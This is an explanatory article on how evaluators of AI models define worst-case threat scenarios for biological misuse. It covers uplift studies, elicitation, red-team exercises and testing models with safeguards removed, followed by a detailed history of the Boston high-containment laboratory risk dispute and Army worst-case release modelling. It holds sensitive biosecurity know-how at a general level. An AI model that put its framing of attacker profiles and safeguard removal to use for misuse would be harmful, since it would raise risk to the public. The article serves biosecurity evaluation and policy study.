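# Defining worst-case scenarios for evaluating AI-enabled biological misuse

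## What a worst case is and why biosecurity evaluations use one

An evaluation for biological misuse tests whether an AI model could help someone do harm with a biological agent, meaning a disease-causing organism or a toxin that living things produce. AI developers usually test new models before release, and government institutes and outside specialists also run these tests. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the fear is that one could give an attacker knowledge they would otherwise lack. Evaluators cannot test for every attack by every possible attacker, so they have to pick a scenario, often the worst one they take seriously.

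The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorted these tests by method in a December 2024 taxonomy. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for the model. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and probe the model in conversation, changing their approach as they go. In a controlled study, one group attempts a task with the model's help, a comparable group attempts it with other resources such as internet search, and researchers compare the groups' results.

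### Uplift and elicitation

Controlled studies measure uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources open to them. Because uplift is a difference, an alarming answer from a model is no proof of it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show the gap with a study of their own (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They asked non-experts to write attack plans, some with a model and some with public tools only, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used what. By one measure, instructions of expert quality turned up in all four domains. Yet the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. In biology, expert-quality text did not amount to a confirmed advantage over people with a search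 engine. (Staff of Amazon, itself a developer, led the study, and the specialists graded written plans, which are a long way from laboratory work.)

How much risk a model seems to add also depends on the baseline. Some developers compare their models with the tools of a fixed past year, others with whatever is public today. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the trade-off. Compared with today's tools, a new model may seem to add little even as the absolute abilities of AI systems rise to a dangerous level. Using a fixed year avoids that problem, but the comparison becomes less relevant as the world changes.

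Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who asks a question once and records a refusal has learnt little about what a persistent user could get. Stronger elicitation may mean better prompts, more attempts, extra software tools, further training, or a version of the model without safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warn that readers often cannot tell why a model scored low. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to elicit it, or safeguards may have hidden it.

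The main practical reason for testing under harsh conditions is that one negative result can cover many milder cases. If the strongest version of a model that anyone could plausibly build fails to help, weaker versions should fail too. Positive results don't extend to milder cases in the same way, since a model that helps an expert with its safeguards removed may be of no use to a beginner with the public version. Harsh conditions make a negative result more reliable, but not conclusive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

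### The parts of a threat scenario

Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of the questions in a test of laboratory troubleshooting correctly. Whether that makes it dangerous depends on who would use it. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Science undergraduates score 60 per cent on the test, so a model that scores below 60 very probably lacks the skill such a group would need. A score above 60 is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing. The 60 per cent threshold depends on the assumed group, and a model that scores 70 might be no help to a state weapons programme with its own virologists.

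Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) also observe, in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, that biological information in general can be hazardous if a rogue state knows it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does, because only the state has the means to act on it. A test score therefore needs a threat scenario, which is a stated combination of assumptions about an attack (many sources call this a "threat model"). McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name at least the type of attacker, the means of misuse and the AI ability of concern. A full scenario has six parts.

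| Part | A mild setting | The worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill and means | One person with little training or money | A state programme with specialists and laboratories |
| Type of agent | A known agent that does not spread between people | A new or altered agent that spreads and that existing medicines do not stop |
| Route to harm | The model helps with one step and the attacker must manage the rest | The model helps with every step |
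| Access to the model | The public product, with safeguards | The model without safeguards, or retrained for the purpose |
| Defences assumed to work | Suppliers, police and health services all do their jobs | None |
| Outcome counted | A hundred casualties | A catastrophe that threatens civilisation |

Each row contains further choices. Zhang breaks the attacker down into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers make assumptions about some of these implicitly. For example, if they give a model a hundred attempts at a question and count any success, they assume an attacker with the patience and money to try that many times. Allowing only five attempts assumes an attacker with less patience or money.

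Access matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights (its numerical parameters), because anyone can then remove the safeguards or retrain the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The Frontier Model Forum points out that defences exist at various stages between an idea and a finished weapon, and that many of them are unrelated to AI. Leaving them out of a scenario is a strong assumption, even if it is unstated.

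"Worst case" has no single meaning because an evaluator can set any one row to its worst value and leave the others alone. It may refer to the most capable model, the most capable attacker or the greatest harm, and these may not coincide. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, states may get less relative uplift from AI than weaker attackers because states can already do so much. An evaluator who picks the most capable attacker may therefore find the least relative uplift. The review adds that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when the user has specialists and advanced laboratories. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users.

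Setting every row to its worst value at once does not solve the problem. If each of the six worst values had an independent 1 in 10 chance of holding, all six would hold together one time in a million. Skilled attackers are more likely to attempt difficult agents, so the values are not independent and the true probability could be much higher. But the scenario would still be unlikely, and it would be a strange one for judging an AI model because its attacker needs AI help the least.

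### Worst imaginable, credible worst and greatest expected harm

The worst imaginable case has no natural limit, because one can always add another misfortune. Lee Clarke, a sociologist who studies disasters, had expected Hurricane Katrina to be worse than it was, and he says in *An Interview with Lee Clarke* that "Worst cases can always be worse." This difficulty ran through the dispute over a high-containment laboratory in Boston between 2003 and 2013. Clarke also accepts that what people call a worst case depends on culture, and a reviewer in Christianity Today called his own use of the phrase "fuzzy".

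A credible worst case is the most harmful scenario left after a stated rule excludes the implausible ones. The case with the greatest expected harm is instead the one with the highest product of probability and damage. Three scenarios with invented numbers show how much these cases can differ.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
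| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| C | 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 |

A planner would choose A to prepare for the most likely attack, B to prepare for the greatest expected harm, and C if only severity mattered. Any of the three could be the credible worst case, depending on how unlikely an attack must be before it is excluded. The worst case is B if the cut-off is a probability of 1 in a million a year, A if it is 1 in 10,000 a year, and C if there is no cut-off.

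Expected harm seems the most principled of these measures, but it depends on the numbers people know least well. If the true chance of C were 1 in 10 million, its expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, overtaking B's and ten times as large. An analyst could not determine from past events which of the two figures for C's chance is right.

The ranking can change again when evaluators measure what a particular AI model adds, which they call its marginal risk. Suppose a model makes A ten times as likely, because A needs only skills that a chatbot can teach, and makes B 10% more likely. A then rises from 0.5 to 5 expected deaths a year, and B from 10 to 11. The model adds 4.5 expected deaths a year through A and 1 through B, although B remains the larger danger overall.

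Two dangers with the same expected harm may still deserve different amounts of attention. In his book on worst-case scenarios, quoted in City Journal, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50 per cent chance of 200. Both come to 100 expected deaths. The magazine's reviewer adds that the larger toll has a much greater psychological effect on the public.

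### Why deliberate harm is different

Much of the practice of estimating probabilities comes from studying accidents, and it applies poorly to malevolent release, the deliberate release of a biological agent. In a laboratory leak, the weather, the number of people nearby and the state of the equipment are matters of chance, and an analyst can estimate how often each condition occurs. An attacker chooses the time, place and method, and can wait for conditions that would rarely coincide with an accident. Attackers also respond to defences, so a government that protects one kind of target may make an attack on another kind more likely.

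The frequency of past attacks is less helpful for the same reason. There have been few biological attacks, and the people and tools behind a future one may differ from those behind the last one. Even assessing the threat can change it. Lewis and colleagues cite Al-Qaeda, which began its biological weapons programme because American officials had expressed concern about bioterrorism.

An attacker will not necessarily carry out the worst scenario an analyst can devise. Attackers have limited means and make mistakes, and some want far less than maximum harm. An assessment that assumes the attacker has both free choice and perfect judgement will overstate the danger.

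### The argument over worst-case reasoning

If the probabilities are this poor, one response is to plan around consequences. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) calls this possibilistic thinking and argues for more of it to balance thinking in probabilities. He observes that nobody expects to die today, yet people consider it irresponsible to go without life insurance. His later article *Possibilistic thinking* adds that large disasters do not provide a meaningful distribution of events from which to calculate probabilities. Clarke still takes likelihood into account, but objects to treating it as the whole of rational thought.

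Irreversible harm provides a separate argument. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that regulators who know neither the size nor the likelihood of such a harm should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because a developer who waits can still publish later but cannot withdraw the weights after publishing them. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein also defends precaution on political grounds, because officials tend to delay when the burdens are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future.

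The best-known objection also comes from Sunstein. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) argues that when strong emotions are at work, people focus on the bad outcome and stop attending to its likelihood, so they treat a 1 per cent chance of disaster almost like a 99 per cent chance. Vivid and recent events distort judgement further. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then falls as memories fade, even though the risk has not fallen. On this account, evaluators may judge a scenario to be the worst because it is the easiest to picture, and may never test a less vivid danger with a higher expected toll. The security writer Bruce Schneier is harsher. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), he says that people who reason from possibilities fill their ignorance with imagination and then treat that ignorance as a reason to act.

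Acting on a worst case also has drawbacks. Sunstein (2003) criticizes people who apply the precautionary principle for overlooking the wider effects of their precautions. Lewis and colleagues give a biological example. In 2013, scientists who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. The secrecy limited how many groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually examined the organism, their results contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins.

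Clarke and Sunstein disagree less than this suggests. In a footnote to *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein allows that people who cannot assign probabilities at all might do well to focus on the worst case and follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Whether that applies here depends partly on whether anyone can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found substantial uncertainty about how far AI systems raise the real-world risk, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That favours some form of worst-case planning, but evaluators still have to judge likelihood, because maximin needs a list of possible outcomes, and anyone who leaves a scenario off the list as too far-fetched has made a rough estimate of its probability.

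## The Boston laboratory dispute, 2003 to 2013

On 30 September 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, granted Boston University's medical centre $128 million to build a laboratory for dangerous infectious diseases. The site was in a crowded part of the city, in the South End and Roxbury neighbourhoods. Some rooms would operate at Biosafety Level 3 and others at Level 4, the strictest of four levels of containment, used for deadly diseases without a treatment, such as Ebola. The National Research Council (2007), an arm of the US National Academies that reviewed the project, noted that the Level 4 rooms took up only 13 per cent of the space but accounted for almost all of the community's concern.

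Residents sued in state court in 2005 and in federal court in 2006, and the federal case lasted until September 2013. During those years the university, the NIH, the courts and two panels of experts had to take a position on the worst case for this building. They disagreed about probabilities and about which events the assessment should include.

The project needed state and federal environmental reviews. Massachusetts law required the developer to write a report and the state's Secretary of Environmental Affairs to certify that it was adequate. Federal law required the NIH to examine the consequences of funding the building, but a federal rule requiring a worst-case analysis was no longer in force. Both laws require officials to inform themselves before they act but do not forbid dangerous projects.

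### Anthrax as the worst case

University Associates, a development partnership of the university and its medical centre, wrote the state report. Its September 2003 draft covered shadows, solar glare, traffic and noise, but not the research planned for the laboratory. The Secretary then asked for a worst-case scenario in which the containment systems failed. She also told University Associates to answer the public's comments, in particular a letter from a Roxbury group calling for a comparison with sites in less crowded areas.

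The state's highest court later described the resulting calculation in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (Cordy and Spina 2007). Consultants supposed that someone dropped a container of anthrax and released ten billion spores, that every containment system failed, and that the exhaust carried spores out of the building for about half an hour. By their estimate, the most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 of a spore. Since nobody can inhale part of a spore, they treated the risk to the public as practically zero. (Read as an average, 0.0024 means a chance of about 1 in 400 of inhaling one whole spore, which is small but isn't zero.)

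The 2004 report defined the worst case in extreme terms. According to the National Research Council, it relied on a "maximum possible risk model", which uses barely conceivable scenarios. Yet the resulting scenario was nearly harmless, because the consultants combined the most severe possible building failure with a disease that does not spread from person to person.

The report also mentioned theft, terrorism, escaped animals and infected staff, but dismissed each risk as insignificant or negligible. The Secretary certified the report on 15 November 2004. Three days earlier, the state's laboratory had confirmed that researchers at the medical centre had caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, in a Level 2 laboratory. University Associates told the Secretary about the three infections in February 2005. She decided that they did not significantly change the project's environmental consequences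 and left the review closed.

### What the state courts required

On 2 August 2006 the Massachusetts Superior Court ruled that the report was inadequate. *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al* (Saris, 2013), the federal ruling that ended the parallel case, quotes the court's reasons. University Associates had "failed to consider any 'worst case' scenario that involved the risk of contagion", whether from an accidental or a malevolent release. It had also failed to consider whether such a release would be "materially less catastrophic" in a less crowded place. The two failures are related because population density matters most for a disease that spreads between people.

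A month later the state ordered an analysis of at least one more worst-case scenario and suggested smallpox, SARS and Ebola as candidates. The National Research Council later pointed out that international law barred the laboratory from holding smallpox.

University Associates and its partners appealed. Massachusetts law limits an environmental report to issues that are "likely to cause damage to the environment", and they argued that the escape of a disease from the laboratory was too improbable to qualify. On 13 December 2007 the Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest, rejected this argument in an opinion by Justice Spina. Spina wrote that "likely" applies to the damage that would follow a release, even if the release itself is improbable.

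Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a release is 1 in 100,000 a year and that a release would have a 90 per cent chance of causing serious damage. The developers' reading uses the chance of both happening, slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year, and allows the report to omit the event. The court's reading uses the 90 per cent chance of serious damage if a release occurs. Spina thought that the chance of serious damage from a release would be extraordinarily high for a Level 4 laboratory in a dense city. He added that precautions against a release do not reduce the damage if one happens.

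Taken alone, this reading sets no lower limit on probability, so any sufficiently harmful disaster would qualify. But Spina also relied on the narrower ground that the Secretary herself had asked for a worst case and then accepted an incomplete one. His practical reason was that an outbreak of a contagious disease would present state agencies with problems that an anthrax release would not, and they could not plan how to limit the damage without an analysis of such an outbreak.

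Justice Cordy agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its reach. State law did not require anyone to study remote contingencies, he said, and the Secretary kept her discretion over what a report had to cover. Hospitals, nursing homes, prisons and food plants might also release something contagious, and he did not want the decision to force worst-case studies on all of them. He thought the Secretary had erred by demanding a study and then certifying the report without it. An official's judgement about each project therefore determined how far the analysis had to go, and neither justice proposed a probability below which an event could be ignored.

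### The National Research Council and the "even worse" case

In September 2006, the NIH promised the federal court a further analysis, and it issued a draft in July 2007. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council to review the science. A committee of 11 specialists was to judge whether the draft was sound and credible, whether it had identified representative worst cases, and whether the risk was greater at one location than another.

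The committee held a public session in October 2007, but the NIH's lawyers had decided that NIH scientists could not answer questions there. The agency replied in writing in the *National Institutes of Health's Technical Clarification Responses to Questions*. When asked how it defined "worst case scenario", it said that the draft had not attempted to define the term, so the question fell outside the technical clarification it could give. When asked why it had not considered malevolent release, as Massachusetts had wanted, it said that it had written the draft under federal law and that the state had never submitted such a request. Massachusetts could comment on the draft like any member of the public.

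The committee therefore had to judge whether the scenarios were worst cases without knowing what the NIH meant by one. In its letter of 29 November 2007, the National Research Council considered naming a particular set of events as the worst case and decided against it. The council wrote that once someone does so, "it is usually possible to construct an 'even worse' case scenario". For example, one infected worker can become two, who go unnoticed for a week when hospitals are short of staff. Clarke's remark that worst cases can always be worse describes the same difficulty, but the committee still had to reach a verdict.

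It did so by asking two other questions. The first was whether the scenarios were sufficient to compare the risks to the communities at the three sites, and the second was whether they were the ones needed to characterise the risks of the laboratory. These questions imply, though the committee did not say so, that an assessor can stop making a scenario worse once further additions would not change the comparison or the overall picture of the risk. A scenario can therefore be severe enough for one purpose and too mild for another. The second question is harder to apply because people may disagree about when their picture of a risk is adequate.

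The committee found the draft neither sound nor credible and said that it had not adequately identified or developed worst cases. The committee added that it was not judging the laboratory itself and that the risks might well prove low at all three sites, but that the NIH had not shown they were.

### Outbreaks too small to compare

The NIH had modelled Ebola, monkeypox, Sabia haemorrhagic fever and Rift Valley fever. Its model showed almost no difference between Boston, suburban Tyngsborough and rural Peterborough for the first three. The committee explained that these three diseases had a basic reproduction number, R0, near or below one. R0 is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If it is below one, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

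An example with invented numbers shows why diseases with an R0 below one cannot reveal a meaningful difference between sites. Suppose people in the city have 10 per cent more contacts than people in the country, so that R0 is 0.55 in the city and 0.5 in the country. An outbreak that starts with one case then has an average total of 2.2 cases in the city and 2 in the country, a difference too small to affect the choice of site. If the R0 values are instead 1.65 and 1.5, which also differ by 10 per cent, the tenth round of infections alone has about 150 cases in the city and 58 in the country, so the site might matter. The committee therefore asked for a disease with an R0 above one.

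Some of the NIH's other assumptions made the simulated outbreaks even smaller. For monkeypox, the modellers assumed that the first patient had an 8.3 per cent chance of infecting each contact, but that later patients had only a 0.03 per cent chance. The committee found no citation to support this 276-fold reduction. At the lower rate, chains of infection would on average stop within three transmissions, wherever the laboratory was. The model also seemed to give each person about ten contacts at work places and service places regardless of population density, which removed one of the main differences between a city and a small town.

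Location seemed to matter only for Rift Valley fever, which mosquitoes carry, and the countryside looked worse than the city. The modellers had assumed that there were cattle, which can carry the infection, in the suburban and rural areas but none in Boston. The committee did not find the result surprising given those assumptions.

The choice of diseases partly reflected what the public had asked for. The NIH had held meetings and collected suggestions, which included an Ebola accident and a poxvirus accident. But diseases are assigned to Level 4 because they are deadly and have no treatment, and they do not have to spread easily. The committee warned that some agents handled in Level 3 rooms might pose a more serious risk. Ebola may have been the easiest danger to picture, much as Sunstein's account of vivid risks would predict, but it was a poor test of whether a city was a worse place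 for the laboratory.

### An assumption that was not equally cautious

The NIH had also assumed that health authorities would do nothing to stop an outbreak, and it called this assumption conservative. In risk assessment, a conservative assumption is one that is likely to overstate the risk. Assessors often make such assumptions so that no one can accuse them of understating a danger.

The National Research Council objected that this assumption did not affect all scenarios equally. Leaving out mosquito control, for instance, may make the rural site look worse but not the city. To use invented figures again, suppose an outbreak would reach 40 people in the city and 20 in the country with a normal response, and 60 and 80 without one. Assuming no response gives a more cautious estimate for each site but reverses their order. A conservative assumption that is safe for estimating the size of one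 risk can therefore mislead when two risks are compared. The committee also noted that many of the model's figures came from real outbreaks in which health authorities did respond, so the NIH had not applied its own assumption consistently.

The draft included no malevolent acts. All but one of its scenarios began with a single infected person, and the other began with a few infected laboratory workers. The committee replied that other kinds of release could have far more serious consequences, and that the NIH should consider a range of deliberate acts, even improbable ones, when choosing credible worst cases. It also noted that the draft ignored accidents with new or poorly understood agents. Such accidents are hard to model because there are no past outbreaks to work from.

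### The 2012 assessment

The NIH then began a new assessment. Tetra Tech, a consulting firm, prepared it. In early 2008 the NIH appointed a Blue Ribbon Panel of 16 specialists to advise it, and it asked the National Research Council's committee to review the work as it progressed. In September 2010 the committee declined to endorse the sample analyses as scientifically and technically sound. According to Boston University, the panel and the committee last met jointly on 2 November 2011, to review a draft that was 90 per cent complete. The final assessment, published in July 2012, was more than 2,700 pages long.

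The new risk assessment covered 13 disease agents, seven for Biosafety Level 3 and six for Level 4. NIH's *Reader's Guide* (2012), an official summary, explains that they were chosen because the laboratory expected to study them, because they worried the public or the courts, and because together they represented the range of agents at those two levels. This time the list included 1918 influenza and SARS, which both spread easily between people.

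They then collected more than 300 incidents that might release an agent, sorted them into 34 types, and reduced these to five scenarios for detailed study. (These are the counts in Saris. The NIH summary gives about 300 incidents and 30 types, and has transport accidents where the judge lists an aircraft crash.)

| Scenario | Estimated frequency | Direct exposure of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Needlestick that nobody notices or reports | Once in 100 to 10,000 years | None |
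| Release from a broken centrifuge tube | Once in 1 to 100 years | None |
| Earthquake that destroys the building | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years | Moderate |
| Aircraft crash into the building | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years | Moderate |
| Malevolent act | No estimate | Moderate |

The assessors reduced 300 incidents to five by choosing bounding scenarios, each with consequences they argued were at least as bad as those of any other scenario in its group. They left out hurricanes, for example, because a hurricane would damage the building in the same way as an earthquake but probably less severely. If the argument holds, an assessor who has shown that the earthquake is tolerable does not have to study the hurricane.

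The assessors also limited how bad a scenario could get. They looked for the maximum reasonably foreseeable accident, which they defined as the most harmful accident that one could reasonably expect from a particular project. According to the NIH summary, they followed federal guidance and considered it sufficient to analyse events down to a frequency of once in 10 million years. This cutoff made "reasonably" more precise and gave an answer to the "even worse" problem, which the 2004 report and the 2007 draft had not done. It works only for events whose frequency can be estimated, such as earthquakes in New England, where there are seismic records.

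For the earthquake, the assessors assumed that the whole building collapsed, that containment failed completely and that the agents from all the laboratories escaped. The nearest members of the public would be about 30 metres away, behind a fence. Even so, their average exposure would be smaller than any dose known to cause infection, with the possible exception of Rift Valley fever virus. The assessors reasoned that the laboratory would keep only small quantities of the agents, that only part of these could become airborne, and that the air would dilute that part.

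An unnoticed needlestick turned out to pose a greater risk to the public than an earthquake, the most violent event on the list. A needlestick exposes one person, but that person can go home and infect others. The NIH summary estimates that an influenza outbreak of more than 1,000 cases would occur once in 10,000 to 1 million years, while onward infection after an earthquake would be expected less than once in a million years. For a contagious disease, the amount that escapes is therefore a poor guide to the eventual number of victims.

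The comparison of sites now included contagious diseases, but the differences in risk were still small. In a simulation, the average resident had 44 contacts a day of at least ten minutes in Boston, 37.6 at the suburban site and 20.8 at the rural one. Yet the estimated risk was only slightly greater in Boston, and the ranges for the three sites overlapped. Commuting explains much of this, because many infections at the smaller sites would occur among people who lived elsewhere. In its decision of 2 January 2013 (Federal Register, 2013), the NIH concluded that the risk to the public was generally low at all three sites.

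### How far an earthquake bounds an attack

Consultants assessed the threat of malevolent acts separately, and the NIH kept their assessment secret for security reasons. Saris read it and outlined it. The consultants studied crime figures, interviewed police and rated how attractive each site would be as a target. They developed 11 worst-case scenarios, ranging from a disgruntled employee who removes and releases a pathogen to extremists who blow up the building. They ranked the threat from insiders above the threat from outsiders.

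The assessors gave none of the 11 malevolent scenarios a frequency. In its guidance, the US Department of Energy called the likelihood of an attack "unknowable" and recommended comparing its consequences with those of a severe accident. The assessors used the earthquake for this comparison and concluded that every malevolent scenario would do less harm than the total collapse of the building.

This is a strong argument about an attack on the building itself. The harm from a release depends on how much of an agent is present, what fraction escapes, and how much of that reaches people. In the total collapse, the first two are already as high as the assessors thought credible. Attackers with explosives cannot release more than the laboratory contains, and the assessors expected them to release less. The assessors also expected an explosion to discharge some material above ground level, where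 the air would dilute it. The argument does not depend on the attackers' motives or the probability of an attack. If the quantities in the building are small enough to make a collapse tolerable, the disease risk from an explosion should be tolerable too.

The comparison with the earthquake does not work for theft. A thief would take only part of the stock, so the amount of agent would be smaller than in the earthquake. But the thief would also choose where to release it, and the calculation covered only people standing 30 metres from a collapsed building. The assessors described a theft followed by a release in a crowded place, but called its consequences speculative and declared them beyond the scope of the report. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that all malevolent acts would be less consequential than the earthquake, which they had shown only for attacks that release an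 agent at the building.

There was also a precedent for theft. The assessment itself reported the FBI's conclusion that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had stolen the anthrax spores used in the 2001 letters, which killed five people. The consultants also ranked insiders as the greatest threat.

Leaving out theft does little damage to a comparison of sites, which was one of the National Research Council's two questions. If a thief can release an agent anywhere, the harm is much the same whether the laboratory is in Boston or in Peterborough. It would matter if theft were easier at one site, but all three were to have the same security on the premises. The omission is harder to defend for the Council's other question, the risk of having the laboratory at all, because theft may be the scenario that matters most there. Yet the NIH summary describes the risk of infections or deaths from "accidents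 or malevolent acts" as generally very low to only remotely possible. The assessors had not estimated how often theft would happen or how many people it would harm, so their reassurance about theft depended on the laboratory's security and on a document that the public could not read.

The consultants also used the 11 scenarios to find security weaknesses and recommend improvements, which Saris declined to describe. A planner can decide to guard against theft without calculating how many people a thief might kill.

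### The federal ruling of 2013

The residents argued that the new assessment was still inadequate, but Saris, then chief judge of the federal district court in Massachusetts, ruled against them on 30 September 2013. She had to decide whether the agency had taken the "hard look" at the consequences of its action that federal environmental law requires, not whether the laboratory was a good idea. She could overturn the assessment only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and she had to defer to the agency's experts on technical questions.

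The residents objected to the bounding argument, saying that an earthquake is a poor stand-in for an attack because it involves no intent to hurt people. Saris agreed that the NIH had not analysed the consequences of the 11 scenarios separately, but she considered it reasonable for the agency to have followed the Energy Department's guidance. She mentioned the excluded theft scenario in her summary of the assessment but not in her reasons, so she never tested the weakest part of the argument.

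The residents also said that terrorists would find Boston a more attractive target than a small town. One method in the secret assessment supported them, since Boston scored highest for its population and proximity. But the consultants had concluded that the risk would be essentially the same at every site with the recommended security in place. The residents could not challenge this because they had never seen the assessment. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Saris tested the conclusion to some extent by asking for evidence on whether the recommended measures were in place. The NIH and the university replied that they had taken the measures or would do so before work began, and that what police had learnt from the bombing was consistent with the assessment.

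The residents also objected to the NIH reducing 300 incidents to five scenarios. They wanted it to estimate the frequency of every incident and add them up. This objection is sound in principle, because the total risk can be large even if no single event is worse than the earthquake. If 20 kinds of accident each happen once in 10,000 years, one of them will happen about once in 500 years. The NIH answered that it could not analyse every scenario, that a sum of only five would mislead people, and that the earthquake and needlestick figures already came close to the total risk to the public. Saris accepted this because both expert groups had supported the method.

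Residents also asked about combinations of events, such as a terrorist taking advantage of an earthquake to steal an agent. The NIH replied that simultaneous events were not reasonably foreseeable. This is plausible for independent accidents, since two rare events seldom coincide. But an earthquake would make the theft easier, so multiplying two separate probabilities would understate the danger. The NIH also replied that this was only one very unlikely case among many theft scenarios.

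Saris had the most trouble with the argument about public transport. Workers in Boston would often commute by bus or train, and the model left out those journeys and any contact shorter than ten minutes. The committee had criticised the 2007 draft for assuming that everyone drove. The NIH replied that no reliable research linked public transport to rates of infection, and that its figures for influenza and SARS already reflected outbreaks in large cities with transit systems, such as Toronto and Singapore. Saris called the omission a shortcoming but excused it for lack of data. She added that the agents most likely to spread on a bus were Level 3 agents, and that Greater Boston already had 11 Level 3 laboratories. That comparison makes the extra risk look small next to the existing one, but it does not measure either risk.

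The residents' argument about human error had some support from the National Research Council's committee, which had criticised the analysis for underestimating how often equipment would fail and staff would ignore procedures. The NIH cited 700,000 hours of work in Level 4 laboratories without a clinical infection, and its own assumption that a needlestick would go unreported, and Saris found this sufficient.

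She gave much weight to the experts' approval and described the committee as having scrutinised and approved the method. But in its last letter, from December 2011, the committee said that the assessment was "closer to reaching its goal" of being scientifically and technically sound, that it would have done some things differently, and that further advice from it would not be useful. The Blue Ribbon Panel was more favourable, calling the study the most rigorous one possible at that point.

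Massachusetts had already certified the university's revised state report on 1 March 2013 and approved Level 3 research the same month. Critics suspected that the analysis favoured Boston because the building had long been standing there. Saris thought it would have been better to take the hard look before funding any research there, but saw no evidence that this would have changed the conclusion. She wrote that a less crowded area might have been the wiser choice, but that it was not the court's job to choose the site. The Level 4 rooms were not yet in use when she ruled.

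## Assumed releases at Fort Detrick, Livermore and Kansas

In Boston, the NIH ignored accidents rarer than once in 10 million years and treated the collapse of the whole building as the worst outcome of an attack. Three other American laboratory projects of the same period set their limits differently. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Army assumed one elaborate accident and calculated how far the contamination would travel. At Livermore in California, the Energy Department used a similar accident as the upper limit for the effects of a terrorist attack. In Kansas, the Department of Homeland Security estimated how likely a release was over the laboratory's lifetime.

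### The Army's maximum credible event

In December 2006 the Army completed an environmental impact statement for new Level 3 and Level 4 laboratories at its Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, in Frederick, and in February 2007 it decided to build them. The statement's worst case was a "maximum credible event", a term from the Army's safety rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum credible event (MCE)* (2002) describes this as "analogous to a realistic worst-case analysis". Analysts must prefer assumptions that lead to more severe consequences over the assumption that every safety control works as designed, but they must also apply a "rule of reason" and keep to realistic or believable events. The regulation gives no probability at which an event stops being believable, so analysts decide for themselves how many failures to combine.

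The Army wanted this technique to show how well existing safeguards work. An improbable accident can help with that, because an analyst who assumes a filter is missing learns how much protection the filter provides. But residents near a laboratory want to know how likely they are to fall ill, and a maximum credible event doesn't include an estimate of how often it would happen.

In the accident assumed for Fort Detrick, a worker forgot the seals on all six tubes in a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples at high speed. The contents leaked and became airborne, the air filters failed, and the organisms escaped through the exhaust stack. The Army modelled this accident with the bacterium that causes Q fever for the Level 3 rooms and with Ebola virus for the Level 4 rooms. It simulated the cloud in a range of weather conditions and found insignificant concentrations at ground level beyond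 300 metres, the shortest distance to the fence. It considered this result conservative because the release was large and the simulated organisms never died in the open air.

### What the reviewers found at Fort Detrick

Residents of Frederick County doubted that the Army had properly considered the risks, and Congress ordered an independent review. The National Research Council's 2010 *Review of the USAMRIID Environmental Impact Statement* (USAMRIID is the institute's acronym) called the risk calculations "incomplete and potentially incorrect". The committee could not reproduce the results because the Army had not supplied the data and settings behind its simulation and outsiders could not inspect the software. It instead tried common alternative models, which gave significantly higher off-site concentrations than the Army had reported, though the committee did not say how much higher. The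 two cautious assumptions had not guaranteed a cautious estimate, because the result also depended on inputs that outsiders could not check.

The committee also objected that the Army seemed to have reported only peak concentrations. A person's risk depends on the total dose, which is the concentration multiplied by the volume of air breathed, summed over the time the cloud is present. In a hypothetical case, one cloud holds 10 particles per litre for one minute and another holds 4 per litre for 20 minutes. Someone who breathes 10 litres a minute would inhale 100 particles from the first cloud and 800 from the second, although the first has the higher peak.

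The Army could not have calculated the number of victims even from a correct dose, because it did not estimate the chance of infection at a given dose or the effect of population density. It also did not model an infected worker passing a disease to family and neighbours, apparently mainly because most of the agents under study rarely spread between people. The committee agreed that most of them rarely do, but pointed out that a single contagious case can do disproportionate harm, and that simple epidemic models could have estimated this from limited data.

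It found the choice of Q fever and Ebola "puzzling". Q fever had no documented transmission between people, and Ebola's only documented route was direct contact with body fluids. Modeling a cloud from an exhaust stack was therefore a poor way to find out whether an escape could start an outbreak. The anthrax scenario in the first Boston report had a similar weakness.

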